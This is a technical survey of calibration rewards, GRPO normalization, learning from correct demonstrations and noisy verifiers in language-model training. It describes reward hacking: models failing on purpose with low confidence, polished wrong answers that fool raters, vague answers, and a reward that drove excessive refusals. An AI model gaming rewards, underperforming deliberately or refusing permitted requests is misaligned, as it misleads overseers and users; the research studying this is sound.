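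Even a reward that passes may give a weak incentive to improve on hard questions. Under RLCR, raising $p$ from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the average reward, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. The membership reward alone would add 0.1 in both cases.

### The link to "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, approach the same problem through exams. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, so a model that always guesses beats one that admits uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how the grader will score errors. With a threshold $t$, a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. Answering then earns, on average,

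$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

so it beats abstaining exactly when $p$ is above $t$. With a threshold of 75%, for example, a wrong answer costs 3 points. An earlier version of the paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), uses the term "behavioral calibration" for a model that follows such thresholds. The model doesn't have to state a number, because its choice to answer or abstain carries the information.

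Tan and colleagues show that rewards for stated confidence are averages of such exams. Imagine that the model states its confidence $c$ before the grader draws a secret threshold $t$. The grader counts the answer if $c$ is above $t$ and otherwise treats it as an abstention. The model wants its answer to count exactly when $p$ is above $t$, so its best report is $c=p$. If $w(t)$ is the weight on each threshold, the average rewards for right and wrong answers are

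$$f(c)=\int_0^c w(t)\,dt,\qquad g(c)=-\int_0^c w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt.$$

With $w(t)=2(1-t)$, the integrals are $2c-c^2$ and $-c^2$, which are RLCR's rewards for right and wrong answers. RLCR is therefore equivalent to an exam with a secret threshold that is more often low than high. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward that passes their test is equivalent to an exam with a secret threshold, plus one constant for right answers and another, no larger, for wrong answers.

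The weights also determine which errors in confidence reduce the expected reward most. Suppose the acceptance probability is 0.7. Under RLCR, reporting either 0.9 or 0.5 reduces the expected reward by 0.04. If all thresholds are equally likely, the reward is $c$ for an accepted answer and $c+\log(1-c)$ for a rejected one, so reporting 0.9 reduces the expected reward by 0.13 and reporting 0.5 reduces it by 0.05. A model that can't learn exact probabilities should then lean towards underconfidence. Tan and colleagues trained models with eight different rewards, and the models' average overconfidence mostly fell as the penalty for overconfidence increased.

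Stating a threshold in the prompt may not be enough if the model hasn't been trained to follow it. Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models from 2025 on 4,326 short factual questions, with thresholds of 0, 50%, 75% and 90%. The models abstained more at higher thresholds, but at 75% and 90% all four had negative total scores, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

### Do models learn to fail on purpose?

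The calculations describe the best policy, but training might not reach it. To test whether it does, Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with several rewards. The questions in one of their datasets, HotpotQA-Modified, require combining facts from different paragraphs, but each question is missing two paragraphs, which makes it harder if those paragraphs are relevant. The table shows accuracy after training.

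| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Membership plus doubled Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Membership plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier term alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The results match the theory well. Doubling the Brier term removed about a sixth of the correct answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. The log score, which rewards failure over a wider range of probabilities, reduced accuracy more at every level. When Tan and colleagues multiplied the log score by about 0.19, so that trying harder increases the expected reward whenever confidence is above 1 in 203, accuracy on hard questions recovered to 20.9%.

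Results on other datasets were less regular. On the mathematics dataset DeepMath-103K, both the doubled Brier term and the full log score drove accuracy to almost zero, even on easy problems. On BigMath, another mathematics dataset, the doubled Brier term barely lowered accuracy on hard problems, from 32.3% under the membership reward to 31.9%. These figures are averages, so the model may nearly always solve some hard problems and nearly always fail the others, in which case it has little to gain by failing on purpose.

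Passing the test doesn't guarantee good accuracy either. The reward with equally likely thresholds passes, but on easy DeepMath-103K problems it produced 33.1% accuracy, compared with 53.1% for the membership reward. The lower accuracy may be partly due to a weaker incentive to improve on hard questions, only about half as strong as RLCR's.

Late in training, the 3-billion-parameter model sometimes answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. When a question lacks the paragraphs needed to answer it, many users would prefer that reply to a guess. But under these rewards, an honest "Unknown" scores the same as a deliberately false name given with zero confidence, and neither helps a user who wants the model's best guess. Tan and colleagues leave open whether such a model should say it lacks information or offer a guess with low confidence.

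Damani and colleagues had tested the log score earlier, with mixed results. In a toy task, the model was given up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. It could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. RLCR reached 34.4% accuracy, while the log-score version chose the invalid answer almost every time and scored 0%. On HotpotQA, however, the log-score version reached 59.5% accuracy, compared with 62.1% for RLCR, and they saw no sign of hacking. They used a larger model than Tan and colleagues and tested it on questions with all the relevant paragraphs present, so their test might not detect a model that gives up only when paragraphs are missing.

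### Training the answer and the confidence together

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA-Modified and tested it on ordinary HotpotQA and on six other datasets of factual, scientific and mathematical questions. They also compared RLCR with a separate classifier of the same size, which they trained to predict whether a model trained on membership reward had answered correctly.

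| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other datasets, accuracy | Other datasets, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Membership reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Membership reward and classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR removed most of the calibration error and lost less than a point of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions it was better than the alternatives, but a typical gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy is still large. When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, RLCR lowered calibration error there from 0.26 to 0.10 and barely changed accuracy. The classifier matched it on calibration and was better at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones.

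RLCR also asks the model to analyze its uncertainty in writing before stating a number, which could explain part of the improvement. But asking the model trained on membership reward for the same analysis lowered its HotpotQA calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model reached 0.09 without the analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward. The improvement was smaller with the newer Qwen3-8B, where RLCR lowered the error from 0.36 to 0.23.

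RLCR scores one answer at a time, so nothing in the reward directly stops the confidences in rival answers from adding up to more than 1, even when only one can be right. Damani and colleagues sampled many answers per question, averaged the confidence for each distinct answer, and added up the averages. The sums clustered around 1 on HotpotQA but exceeded 1 on unfamiliar datasets, where the model was sometimes confident in contradictory answers.

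### Training only the confidence

Another way to prevent deliberate failure is to keep the reward from influencing the answer. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini et al., 2025) has the model answer first, treats that answer as part of the question, asks for a confidence from 0 to 10, and applies the log score only to the confidence. The model can't raise its reward by answering badly, so the reward needs no bonus for correct answers. The software clips the confidence slightly away from 0 and 1 to keep the loss finite.

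Training reduced an 8-billion-parameter model's calibration error on TriviaQA from 0.346 to 0.023, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. The chance that a random right answer had higher confidence than a random wrong one rose from 59% to 86%, counting ties as half, so the trained model did much more than report its average accuracy every time. A small classifier using the model's internal activity had a similar calibration error (0.019) but separated right from wrong answers slightly less well (82%).

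The skill transferred unevenly. On medical exam questions, calibration error fell from 0.448 to 0.115 without further training. On commonsense questions it didn't fall (0.282 before, 0.293 after), although the model got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

Damani and colleagues tried both versions of confidence-only training on a model already trained for accuracy. When the Brier reward applied to the whole output, accuracy fell to 0% and calibration error to 0.00, as the arithmetic predicts. When it applied only to the analysis and the confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and calibration error was 0.08. But a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one only 53% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 69% for RLCR. They suggest that a model trained for accuracy alone may be a poor starting point for learning confidence. The results on TriviaQA, where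 training started from an ordinary instruction-tuned model, are consistent with that explanation.

### Several answers, each with its own confidence

A single confidence tells the user nothing about the alternatives. Puri and colleagues extend RLCR to a model that gives $K$ different answers $a_1,\dots,a_K$ with confidences $c_1,\dots,c_K$. If $v_i$ is 1 when answer $a_i$ is correct and 0 otherwise, the reward is

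$$\sum_{i=1}^K v_i-\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K (c_i-v_i)^2.$$

As with the separate Brier scores in the A/B/C example, the model does best by reporting each answer's own acceptance probability $m_i$. An honestly reported answer then contributes $m_i-m_i(1-m_i)/K$ on average. This always rises with $m_i$, so the model should list the $K$ answers most likely to be accepted. The formula also rewards progress on unlikely answers more than RLCR does, because it averages the Brier terms but adds up the correct answers. With three answers, the slope at $m_i=0$ is 2/3, compared with 0 for RLCR.

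Puri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give three answers at a time on DDXPlus, the medical dataset described earlier, and on two other datasets, HotpotQA-Modified and MBPP. Each HotpotQA-Modified question has one right answer. MBPP consists of short programming tasks, and many different programs can pass a task's tests.

On DDXPlus, training a model to give three answers produced more correct diagnoses but made the first one less reliable. With membership reward alone, the three-answer model scored 0.79 for correct diagnoses per set, compared with 0.62 for three separate samples from a model trained to give one. Its first diagnosis was right 42% of the time, compared with 50% for the single-answer model. With the Brier terms included, the three-answer model scored 0.77 and the single-answer model 0.65, and their first diagnoses were right 43% and 55% of the time, respectively.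 The reward for a correct diagnosis is the same in any position, so training does not encourage the model to put the best one first.

The size of the gain is uncertain. Puri and colleagues define the score as the share of answers that are correct, but under that definition a random answer from the single-answer model would be right 62% of the time instead of 50%. Some MBPP scores are also above 1, which is impossible for a share. The MBPP accuracies don't depend on that definition, and they show the first of three programs passing 48% of the time, compared with 27% for the single-answer model. Both models were trained with Brier terms.

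The confidences were accurate on DDXPlus, where the calibration error for the first diagnosis was 0.01. On HotpotQA-Modified the error was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the single-answer version of RLCR. The model's three confidences tended to add up to 1, as if one of its answers had to be right, although fewer than 30% of its sets contained the right answer. A sum well below 1 would have earned more reward, but the model did not learn to lower its confidences during training.

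Accurate confidences for separate answers don't determine the probability that at least one is acceptable. Puri and colleagues estimate it by treating the answers as independent, which gives $1-\prod_i(1-c_i)$. For A and B in the earlier A/B/C example, this formula gives 0.92, but raters accept at least one of them only 80% of the time. A designer who needs this probability should ask for it as a separate forecast.

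### When the training algorithm undoes the reward

When a model forecasts something its output doesn't affect, such as whether an experiment will succeed, it has no way to fail on purpose, so a proper score is safe without a bonus. Training can still produce badly wrong probabilities if the algorithm changes the reward before using it.

The standard version of GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) show in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that this division causes overconfidence.

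A group of two forecasts shows why. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and the model samples one forecast of 0.7 and one of 0.9. If the event happens, their Brier rewards are −0.09 and −0.01, so subtracting the average leaves the forecast of 0.9 with +0.04. If the event doesn't happen, the rewards are −0.49 and −0.81, and the forecast of 0.9 gets −0.16. On average it gets $0.7\times0.04-0.3\times0.16=-0.02$, so training correctly moves the model towards 0.7.

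Dividing by the standard deviation turns +0.04 into +1 and −0.16 into −1. The average for the forecast of 0.9 is now $0.7-0.3=+0.4$, so training moves the model towards 0.9. The Brier score discourages overconfidence because the occasional loss is larger than the frequent gains, but the division makes them the same size. The same calculation favours 0.99 over 0.9, so the forecasts keep moving towards certainty.

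Bereket and Leskovec confirmed this with the log score. In a simulation with 20 categories of question, standard GRPO pushed the forecasts to the extremes of 0.01 and 0.99, and calibration error was 0.239. Without the division by the standard deviation, it was 0.002. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on data from real experiments to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a cell. Calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy was almost the same in both versions (67% and 68%), so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Two other common algorithms, PPO and RLOO, don't divide by the standard deviation, and both produced calibrated forecasts.

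Bereket and Leskovec found the same bias when they analysed the training signal for the Brier score, but they didn't train models with that score. Their analysis also assumes that every forecast in a group faces the same outcome. When a model chooses its own answers, a group can contain both right and wrong ones, so the bias may differ in size. Damani and colleagues still leave out the division, following work by Turtel and colleagues on training models to forecast real events. Tan and colleagues also leave it out.

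Dividing by the standard deviation also interferes with stated thresholds. Suppose half the outputs in a group are wrong answers and half are abstentions. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 9 points at 90%. After GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, wrong answers get −1 and abstentions get +1 at both thresholds, so the model can't learn from this group that errors matter more at 90%. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same happens in every group with only two different rewards. Groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions keep some information about the threshold, but they were rare in training. This explains why an earlier attempt to teach one model many thresholds failed. When He and colleagues repeated that attempt, the model abstained about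 equally often at every threshold.

Without the division, a few questions with high thresholds can dominate training, because the penalty $t/(1-t)$ grows without limit as the threshold $t$ approaches 1. He and colleagues therefore multiply all the rewards for a question by $(1-t)^b$ and raise $b$ gradually from 0 to 1. At $b=1$, a right answer earns $1-t$, a wrong one earns $-t$, and answering earns $p-t$ on average. The model should still answer exactly when $p$ is above $t$, whatever the value of $b$.

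With these changes, a single 4-billion-parameter model learned to respond to the threshold in its prompt. As the threshold rose from 10% to 90%, its average abstention rate across eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model still answered too often at the highest threshold, where its accuracy should have been at least 90%.

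## Learning to give acceptable answers without estimating probabilities

A stated confidence helps a user decide whether to rely on an answer, but some tasks only need the answer. A contestant in a mathematics competition needs only one correct proof, however common the other valid proofs are. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* treats giving one acceptable answer as the real aim of supervised fine-tuning, and quotes the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's advice to "not solve a more general problem as an intermediate step". Here the more general problem is learning how often experts give each acceptable answer.

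Predicting an expert's answers can be impossible even when giving acceptable answers is trivial. Suppose every answer to every question is acceptable. Any model then succeeds without training. But the expert may choose among the answers arbitrarily, so past choices don't help predict the expert's answer to a new question.

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* assumes that a rule specifies which answers are acceptable for each question, and that the learner knows a class of possible rules that includes the true one. Theories of fine-tuning often assume instead that the expert's way of answering belongs to a small known class. In the paper's setting, each training question comes with one correct answer, called a demonstration, which the expert can choose in any way from the acceptable set. The designer therefore needs neither a mixing matrix nor the assumption of coarsening at random.

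### How maximum likelihood can fail

Suppose the only possible answers are 0 and 1, and the class has two rules. For every question, the strict rule accepts only 0, and the lenient rule accepts both answers. The strict rule is the true one, so every demonstration is 0.

Maximum likelihood selects the policy that gives the demonstrations the highest probability, among the policies that at least one rule allows. One such policy always answers 0. Another, which the lenient rule allows, answers 0 to the training questions and 1 to all others. Both give the demonstrations a probability of 1, so they have the same log loss. If nearly all future questions are new, the second policy is nearly always wrong. More data doesn't remove the problem, because for any number of demonstrations, the pool of questions can be so large that almost all of it remains unseen.

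This failure is consistent with the log score being proper, because it concerns questions that have no demonstrations. The theorem also shows only that some maximum-likelihood policy fails. A neural network trained only on answers of 0 would probably answer 0 to new questions too, but that would be due to how networks generalize, which the likelihood doesn't describe.

Maximum likelihood can still fail if each rule is allowed only one policy, which chooses evenly among the answers the rule accepts. Suppose there is a single question with 20 possible answers. The true rule accepts 11 of them, a false rule accepts 10, and the expert always gives the one answer that both accept. That answer has a probability of 1/11 under the true rule's policy and 1/10 under the false rule's, so maximum likelihood selects the false rule. The resulting model is right 10% of the time, however many demonstrations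 it gets, although copying the expert would be right every time.

*TMS* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning methods, warns that training on one reference answer gives no positive signal for other valid answers and can suppress them, especially if training continues for too long. If the goal is one acceptable answer, losing the others does no harm on the training questions, but it could on a new question where the reference approach fails and a suppressed one would have worked.

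### A weighted vote

A simple alternative is a majority vote. The learner deletes every rule that rejects a demonstration, then gives the answer that most of the remaining rules accept. This eventually works, but it can be very slow because a mistake may eliminate only one rule. For some classes of a million rules, the learner makes at least 499,999 mistakes.

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* reduces this to 19 with one change. Every rule starts with a weight of 1, and each round has three steps:

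1. The learner gives the answer $\hat y$ with the most support, meaning the greatest total weight of rules that accept it.
2. The expert shows one correct answer, $y$.
3. Rules that reject $y$ drop to zero. Rules that accept $y$ but reject $\hat y$ double their weight. Rules that accept both stay the same.

The learner never finds out whether $\hat y$ was correct, so it doubles the weight of the rules that voted against $\hat y$ in case they were right.

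The proof that this works is short. Let $a$ be the total weight of the rules that accept $y$ but not $\hat y$, let $b$ be the weight of those that accept $\hat y$ but not $y$, and let $c$ be the weight of those that accept both. Since $\hat y$ won the vote, $b+c\ge a+c$, so $b\ge a$. The update adds $a$ to the total weight and removes at least $b$, so the total never exceeds its starting value, which is the number of rules $n$. The true rule accepts every demonstration, so it never drops to zero, and its weight doubles whenever the learner makes a mistake. After $M$ mistakes its weight is therefore $2^M$, and

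$$2^M\le n,\qquad M\le\log_2 n.$$

The number of questions doesn't appear in the bound, and neither does the number of possible or acceptable answers.

A class of three rules illustrates the update. The possible answers are 1, 2 and 3, and the rules accept {2, 3}, {1, 3} and {1, 2} for every question. Each rule starts with a weight of 1, so each answer has a support of 2. Suppose the true rule is {2, 3}, the learner answers 1 and the expert shows 3. The weight of {2, 3} doubles to 2, {1, 3} stays at 1 and {1, 2} drops to zero. Both remaining rules accept 3, so the learner answers 3 from then on and makes no more mistakes. In the strict and lenient example, both rules support 0 and only one supports 1, so the learner is right from the start.

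To train on a fixed dataset, the designer runs the algorithm over it once and saves the weights before each example. The final model answers each new question with one of the saved versions, chosen at random. With a million rules and 1,000 demonstrations, its expected error rate is at most 1.9%.

If experts make mistakes, deleting rules is too harsh, because one bad demonstration could eliminate the true rule. A softer version only reduces the weights of rules that score the demonstration poorly. It also handles graded rewards, and its guarantee is relative to the expert's average reward. However, for a shortfall of at most $\varepsilon$, the required number of demonstrations grows like $1/\varepsilon$ with perfect experts but can grow like $1/\varepsilon^2$ with imperfect ones.

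### Adding a verdict or the full set

*Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) compares demonstrations with two richer kinds of feedback. If some rule in a finite class of $n$ rules is right about every question, a learner can keep its mistakes to at most $\log_2 n$ with any of the three kinds of feedback. For infinite classes, the best possible bound comes from a game in which an opponent chooses the questions and the feedback. It is exactly the number of mistakes the opponent can force while at least one rule still fits all the feedback.

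The differences become much larger when no rule in the class fits. Pour and colleagues then measure regret, the learner's number of mistakes minus the number made by the best rule in the class. The table shows how regret can grow over $T$ rounds.

| Feedback after each answer | Where it arises | Regret when no rule fits |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | Fine-tuning on one response per prompt | Proportional to $T$ for some classes |
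| One correct answer and a verdict on the learner's answer | Reference answers combined with reliable verdicts from users or a checker | At most about $\sqrt T$ |
| The full acceptable set | Questions with a complete answer key | At most about $\sqrt T$, and constant for some classes |

The three-rule class can produce the worst case. The same question comes up every round, and the demonstrations are 1, 2 and 3 in random order, each a third of the time. One of the answers, say 1, is special. When the demonstration is 1, only 1 is acceptable. Otherwise, both 2 and 3 are acceptable. The rule {2, 3} is then wrong in a third of the rounds, as is always answering 2. But the demonstrations would look the same if 2 or 3 were the special answer, so the learner can't know which answer to avoid. Any learner is therefore wrong in at least four ninths of the rounds for some choice of the special answer.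 Over 900 rounds, that is at least 400 mistakes, compared with 300 for the best rule.

Verdicts on individual answers solve this problem, because the learner can try each answer and see how often it is accepted. Unlike the bound for full sets, the general bound for this feedback also grows with the square root of the number of possible answers, since a verdict on one answer may give no information about the others. This growth is tolerable for a short list of possible answers, but it makes the bound useless for essays.

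With full sets, the three-rule class has an expected regret of at most $\log_2 3$, about 1.6, however long the game lasts. With a single correct answer per question, regret normally has to grow at least like $\sqrt T$. The difference arises partly because Pour and colleagues count a rule as wrong unless its set matches the acceptable set exactly. A rule that lists nine of ten acceptable answers counts as wrong, although any answer taken from it would be right. The learner only has to name one acceptable answer, so it has an easier task than the rules it competes with.

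Demonstrations can be useless if a rule counts as right whenever all its answers are acceptable. Suppose one rule allows only the answer 1, another allows only 2, and one of these answers is always acceptable. If the expert always shows a different acceptable answer, chosen at random from 3 to 100, the learner never finds out which rule to follow.

Demonstrations can also be insufficient when a rule does fit. Hanneke and colleagues give an example with three answers and infinitely many questions. Under each ordinary rule, 1 is always acceptable, along with either 2 or 3, depending on the question. One exceptional rule accepts 2 and 3 for every question but never 1. If the learner tries 1 once and is told whether it is acceptable, it learns whether the true rule is exceptional and can then give the same acceptable answer to every question. But if an expert never shows 1, the learner can't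 tell which kind of rule is true. It can answer 1, which is always wrong under the exceptional rule, or answer 2 or 3 to new questions, which may be wrong half the time under an ordinary one. For such classes, checking the learner's own answers provides information that no number of expert answers can replace.

### Giving several answers

A learner may also be allowed to return several answers and be scored on the best one, with training data that still contain one demonstration per question. For perfect experts, $n$ rules and $k$ answers per question, *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* lowers the mistake bound to $\log_{k+1} n$. With a million rules and three answers, the learner makes at most 9 mistakes, compared with at most 19 when it returns one answer.

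*The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) shows that the benefit of giving multiple answers is greater when experts are imperfect. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them right, and experts choose the right one 52% of the time. A learner that gives both answers needs no demonstrations, but a learner that gives only one has to work out which answer the experts favour. By a standard calculation, doing so with 95% reliability takes about 1,700 demonstrations, and four times as many if the experts are right only 51% of the time.

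Chakraborty and Ma prove that this holds more generally. With two or more answers, the required number of demonstrations grows like $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$, however poor the experts are. Returning more answers also reduces the dependence on the number of rules from $\log n$ to $\log n/\log k$. If one model has to match the experts under every rule in the class at once, the improvement in $\varepsilon$ remains, but the improvement in the number of rules can disappear.

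The comparison favours the learner because it sets the best of $k$ answers against the expert's single answer. This is reasonable when a proof checker or a set of software tests can pick out the good answer, but a patient who receives two contradictory diagnoses still has to choose between them. Chakraborty and Ma leave open the effect of an imperfect checker.

### From finite classes to large models

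Even a logarithmic bound can be large when the number of rules is enormous. If a rule is a neural network with $N$ parameters, each stored as a 32-bit number, there are up to $2^{32N}$ rules and the bound is $32N$ mistakes. For a network with a billion parameters, the bound is 32 billion mistakes, which guarantees nothing for a training set with fewer examples than that. A direct implementation would also have to store a separate weight for every possible network.

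Many of these networks behave almost identically, so counting them all is crude. *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, 2026) instead counts how many representative reward functions are needed to approximate all the others. The method takes a vote among these representatives on whether an answer is nearly the best available, combining several standards of "nearly", from loose to strict. The total shortfall in reward then stays below a fixed limit no matter how many questions arrive, even for some classes of neural networks. But the limit grows with the number of parameters, and for a billion-parameter network it is more than three billion times the largest possible shortfall on one question.

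In general, the computation required also grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Dewasurendra gives an efficient version for problems with one unknown parameter and tests it on film ratings from ten people. A fitted model described each person's taste except for one number, which the algorithm had to learn. Over 256 menus of ten films, the algorithm's total shortfall averaged 3.5, compared with 14.8 for choosing the film each person had rated highest. The fitted model also defined which choices were best, so the test shows that the algorithm can learn from imperfect demonstrations but doesn't show whether people would like its recommendations.

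For infinite classes, the number of demonstrations needed can again depend on the number of acceptable answers. Hanneke and colleagues consider questions with at most $\ell$ acceptable answers and prove that some classes need on the order of $1/\varepsilon^{\ell}$ demonstrations for an error rate of $\varepsilon$. The same classes need only about $1/\varepsilon$ full sets or verdicts. With three acceptable answers, halving the error rate can take eight times as many demonstrations but only about twice as many verdicts. The growth can be steeper with more acceptable answers, and a theorem can have far more than three valid proofs. The finite-class bound avoids this growth only because it already grows with the size of the class.

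These worst-case bounds don't account for the extensive knowledge of good answers that a pretrained language model starts with. That knowledge is also encoded as a policy, whereas the weighted vote needs a class of rules. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* leaves open how to build such a class from a pretrained model, and whether a practical approximation of the vote would beat ordinary fine-tuning.

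### An answer without a confidence

An answer's share of the vote can't serve as its acceptance probability, because the weights depend on which answers the learner happened to give. In the three-rule example, the demonstration 3 fits {2, 3} and {1, 3} equally well, but {2, 3} ends up with twice the weight only because the learner said 1. If the learner had said 2, {1, 3} would have doubled instead. A designer who wants the acceptance probability has to collect verdicts on the model's answers and reward honest confidence separately.

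The mistake bound doesn't replace a confidence estimate either. It limits the total number of mistakes but doesn't identify which answers are wrong, so all 19 mistakes could be on the questions where they do the most harm.

The basic version of the algorithm also assumes that every question has a correct answer. If a user asks for the date of an event that never happened, the algorithm will still choose a date by vote. The version with graded rewards allows such questions, but it is only guaranteed to do about as well as the expert. If every date earns zero reward, inventing one carries no penalty.

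The designer can add "it never happened" to the possible answers, with rules that accept it when it is true. The demonstrations then have to include questions about events that never happened. If experts only contribute questions they can answer with a date, two rules that differ only on questions about such events will always have the same weight, and the vote between them will be a tie.

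## Answers that win acceptance without being right

Suppose raters accept 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If an answer has a 50% chance of being right, they accept it with probability $0.5\times0.95+0.5\times0.30=0.625$. A model trained on their verdicts with a proper reward maximizes its expected reward by stating 62.5% confidence. That forecasts the verdict accurately, but a user who reads it as the chance that the answer is right will trust the answer too much. More generally, if the answer is right with probability $q$, raters accept it with probability $0.30+0.65q$, so the reward favors stating 30% confidence even in an answer the model can tell is wrong.

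### Correcting for the raters' errors

A designer who knows the two error rates can change the score so that 50% becomes the best report. Let $a$ be the probability that raters accept a right answer and $b$ the probability that they accept a wrong one. Let $S_1(c)$ and $S_0(c)$ be the ordinary scores for a confidence $c$ when the answer is right and when it is wrong. The designer needs one score for acceptance, $T_1$, and one for rejection, $T_0$, that average out to the ordinary scores:

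$$aT_1+(1-a)T_0=S_1,\qquad bT_1+(1-b)T_0=S_0.$$

Solving the two equations gives

$$T_1=\frac{(1-b)S_1-(1-a)S_0}{a-b},\qquad T_0=\frac{aS_0-bS_1}{a-b}.$$

Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, call this a surrogate scoring rule. It is the two-outcome case of the matrix correction for marked sets. With the Brier score, it counts an acceptance as 1.08 instead of 1 and a rejection as −0.46 instead of 0. At an acceptance rate of 62.5%, these values average 0.5, so the model gets the best average score by reporting 50%.

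The correction makes the score noisier. The gap between the scores for acceptance and rejection grows by a factor of $1/(a-b)$, which is about 1.5 here. If raters accepted 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, the factor would be 10, and the designer would need about a hundred times as many verdicts for the same precision. If the two rates are equal, the verdicts contain no information about correctness and no correction exists.

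Liu and Chen also show how to estimate the rates without any known answers, from how often raters agree. Suppose 60% of answers are right and each rater has the error rates above. A single rater then accepts 69% of answers, two raters both accept 57.8%, and three all accept 52.5%. If the verdicts were unrelated, two raters would both accept only 47.6%. These three acceptance frequencies determine the share of right answers and both error rates, provided the designer knows whether more than half the answers are right. Without that knowledge, the same frequencies also fit a case in which 40% of answers are right and raters accept most of the wrong ones.

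The calculation assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that 30% of the wrong answers are convincing enough to fool every rater, and the rest fool none. Each rater still accepts 30% of wrong answers, but two raters now both accept 66.2% of all answers, and three all accept 63.4%. Because the same equations treat these shared mistakes as agreement on right answers, they imply that raters accept only 0.1% of wrong answers and that 72% of answers are right.

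El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) applied the correction to accept/reject rewards for language models in *Noise-corrected GRPO*. They estimated the error rates of existing reward models on a fifth of the training data, after corrupting half of the correct answers, for instance by changing numbers. In the best case, a billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics problems went from 52.5% to 59.2%. The gains on programming tasks were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

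It's less clear that the correction itself caused the improvement. El Mansouri and colleagues use one pair of error rates for all questions. The version of GRPO that produced that best case subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The subtraction cancels the constant part of the correction, so every reward is simply multiplied by 1.7. A weaker KL penalty might have had much the same effect. With fixed error rates, a right answer is always more likely to be accepted than a wrong one, so the correction matters mainly for the stated confidence.

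Random errors can still reduce accuracy. El Mansouri and colleagues simulated rating errors in which 30% of wrong answers were accepted and 40% of right ones were rejected. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 24.9% on a mathematics benchmark without a correction for these errors, 31.6% with it, and 52.2% when the verdicts were perfect. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found that the accuracy gap persisted in two smaller models even when they sampled many more answers per question, contrary to some theories that predict such errors only slow learning down.

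### When the model chooses its errors

The correction treats $b$ as a property of the raters, but $b$ also depends on the answers. Suppose the model can give a plain answer that is right 50% of the time, or a polished argument for an answer that is right 20% of the time. Raters accept 95% of right answers in either style, but they also accept 80% of wrong answers when the argument is polished. They therefore accept the polished answer with probability $0.2\times0.95+0.8\times0.80=0.83$.

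A designer who still uses $b=0.30$ converts this into $(0.83-0.30)/0.65$, or 82%. Under the corrected score, the model scores highest by stating 82% confidence in answers that are right 20% of the time. If the designer adds a corrected reward for right answers, as in RLCR, the polished answer earns 0.66 on average and the plain one 0.25. Both the verdicts and the calibration look excellent here, whereas deliberate failure with low confidence would be visible in the verdicts.

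Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that nothing recorded during such training can show that an accepted answer is wrong, because the prompts, answers, verdicts and gradients would be the same if every accepted answer were right. For the same reason, no method that uses only these records is guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without also reducing right answers.

One experiment demonstrated the problem with a half-billion-parameter model trained to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint that was correct only in those two digits. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were right. The outcome depends partly on where training starts. In a simpler simulation, training improved correctness when 10% of the initially accepted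 answers were wrong, but when half were wrong, correctness fell from the start.

### Vague answers and lists

A vague answer wins acceptance because it gives a rater little to object to, and it can win even if the rater never makes a mistake. Suppose a model is 50% sure that a treaty dates from 1815 and certain that it dates from the nineteenth century. Under RLCR, an answer with honestly reported confidence earns, on average, the square of its acceptance probability, so the exact year earns 0.25 and the century earns 1. The vague answer is true and the model's confidence in it is accurate, but it may be useless to someone who asked for the year. Better information about truth doesn't remove this incentive, so the designer has to specify how precise an acceptable answer must be.

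Refusing to answer is an extreme case. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on safety questions about images using several rewards. A reward that scored only the structure of the output strongly favoured refusals and led models to refuse too often. Adding points for keywords from a reference answer stopped models from exploiting the reward this way. But a keyword match doesn't show that the model used the image, so this remedy prevents evasion more than guessing.

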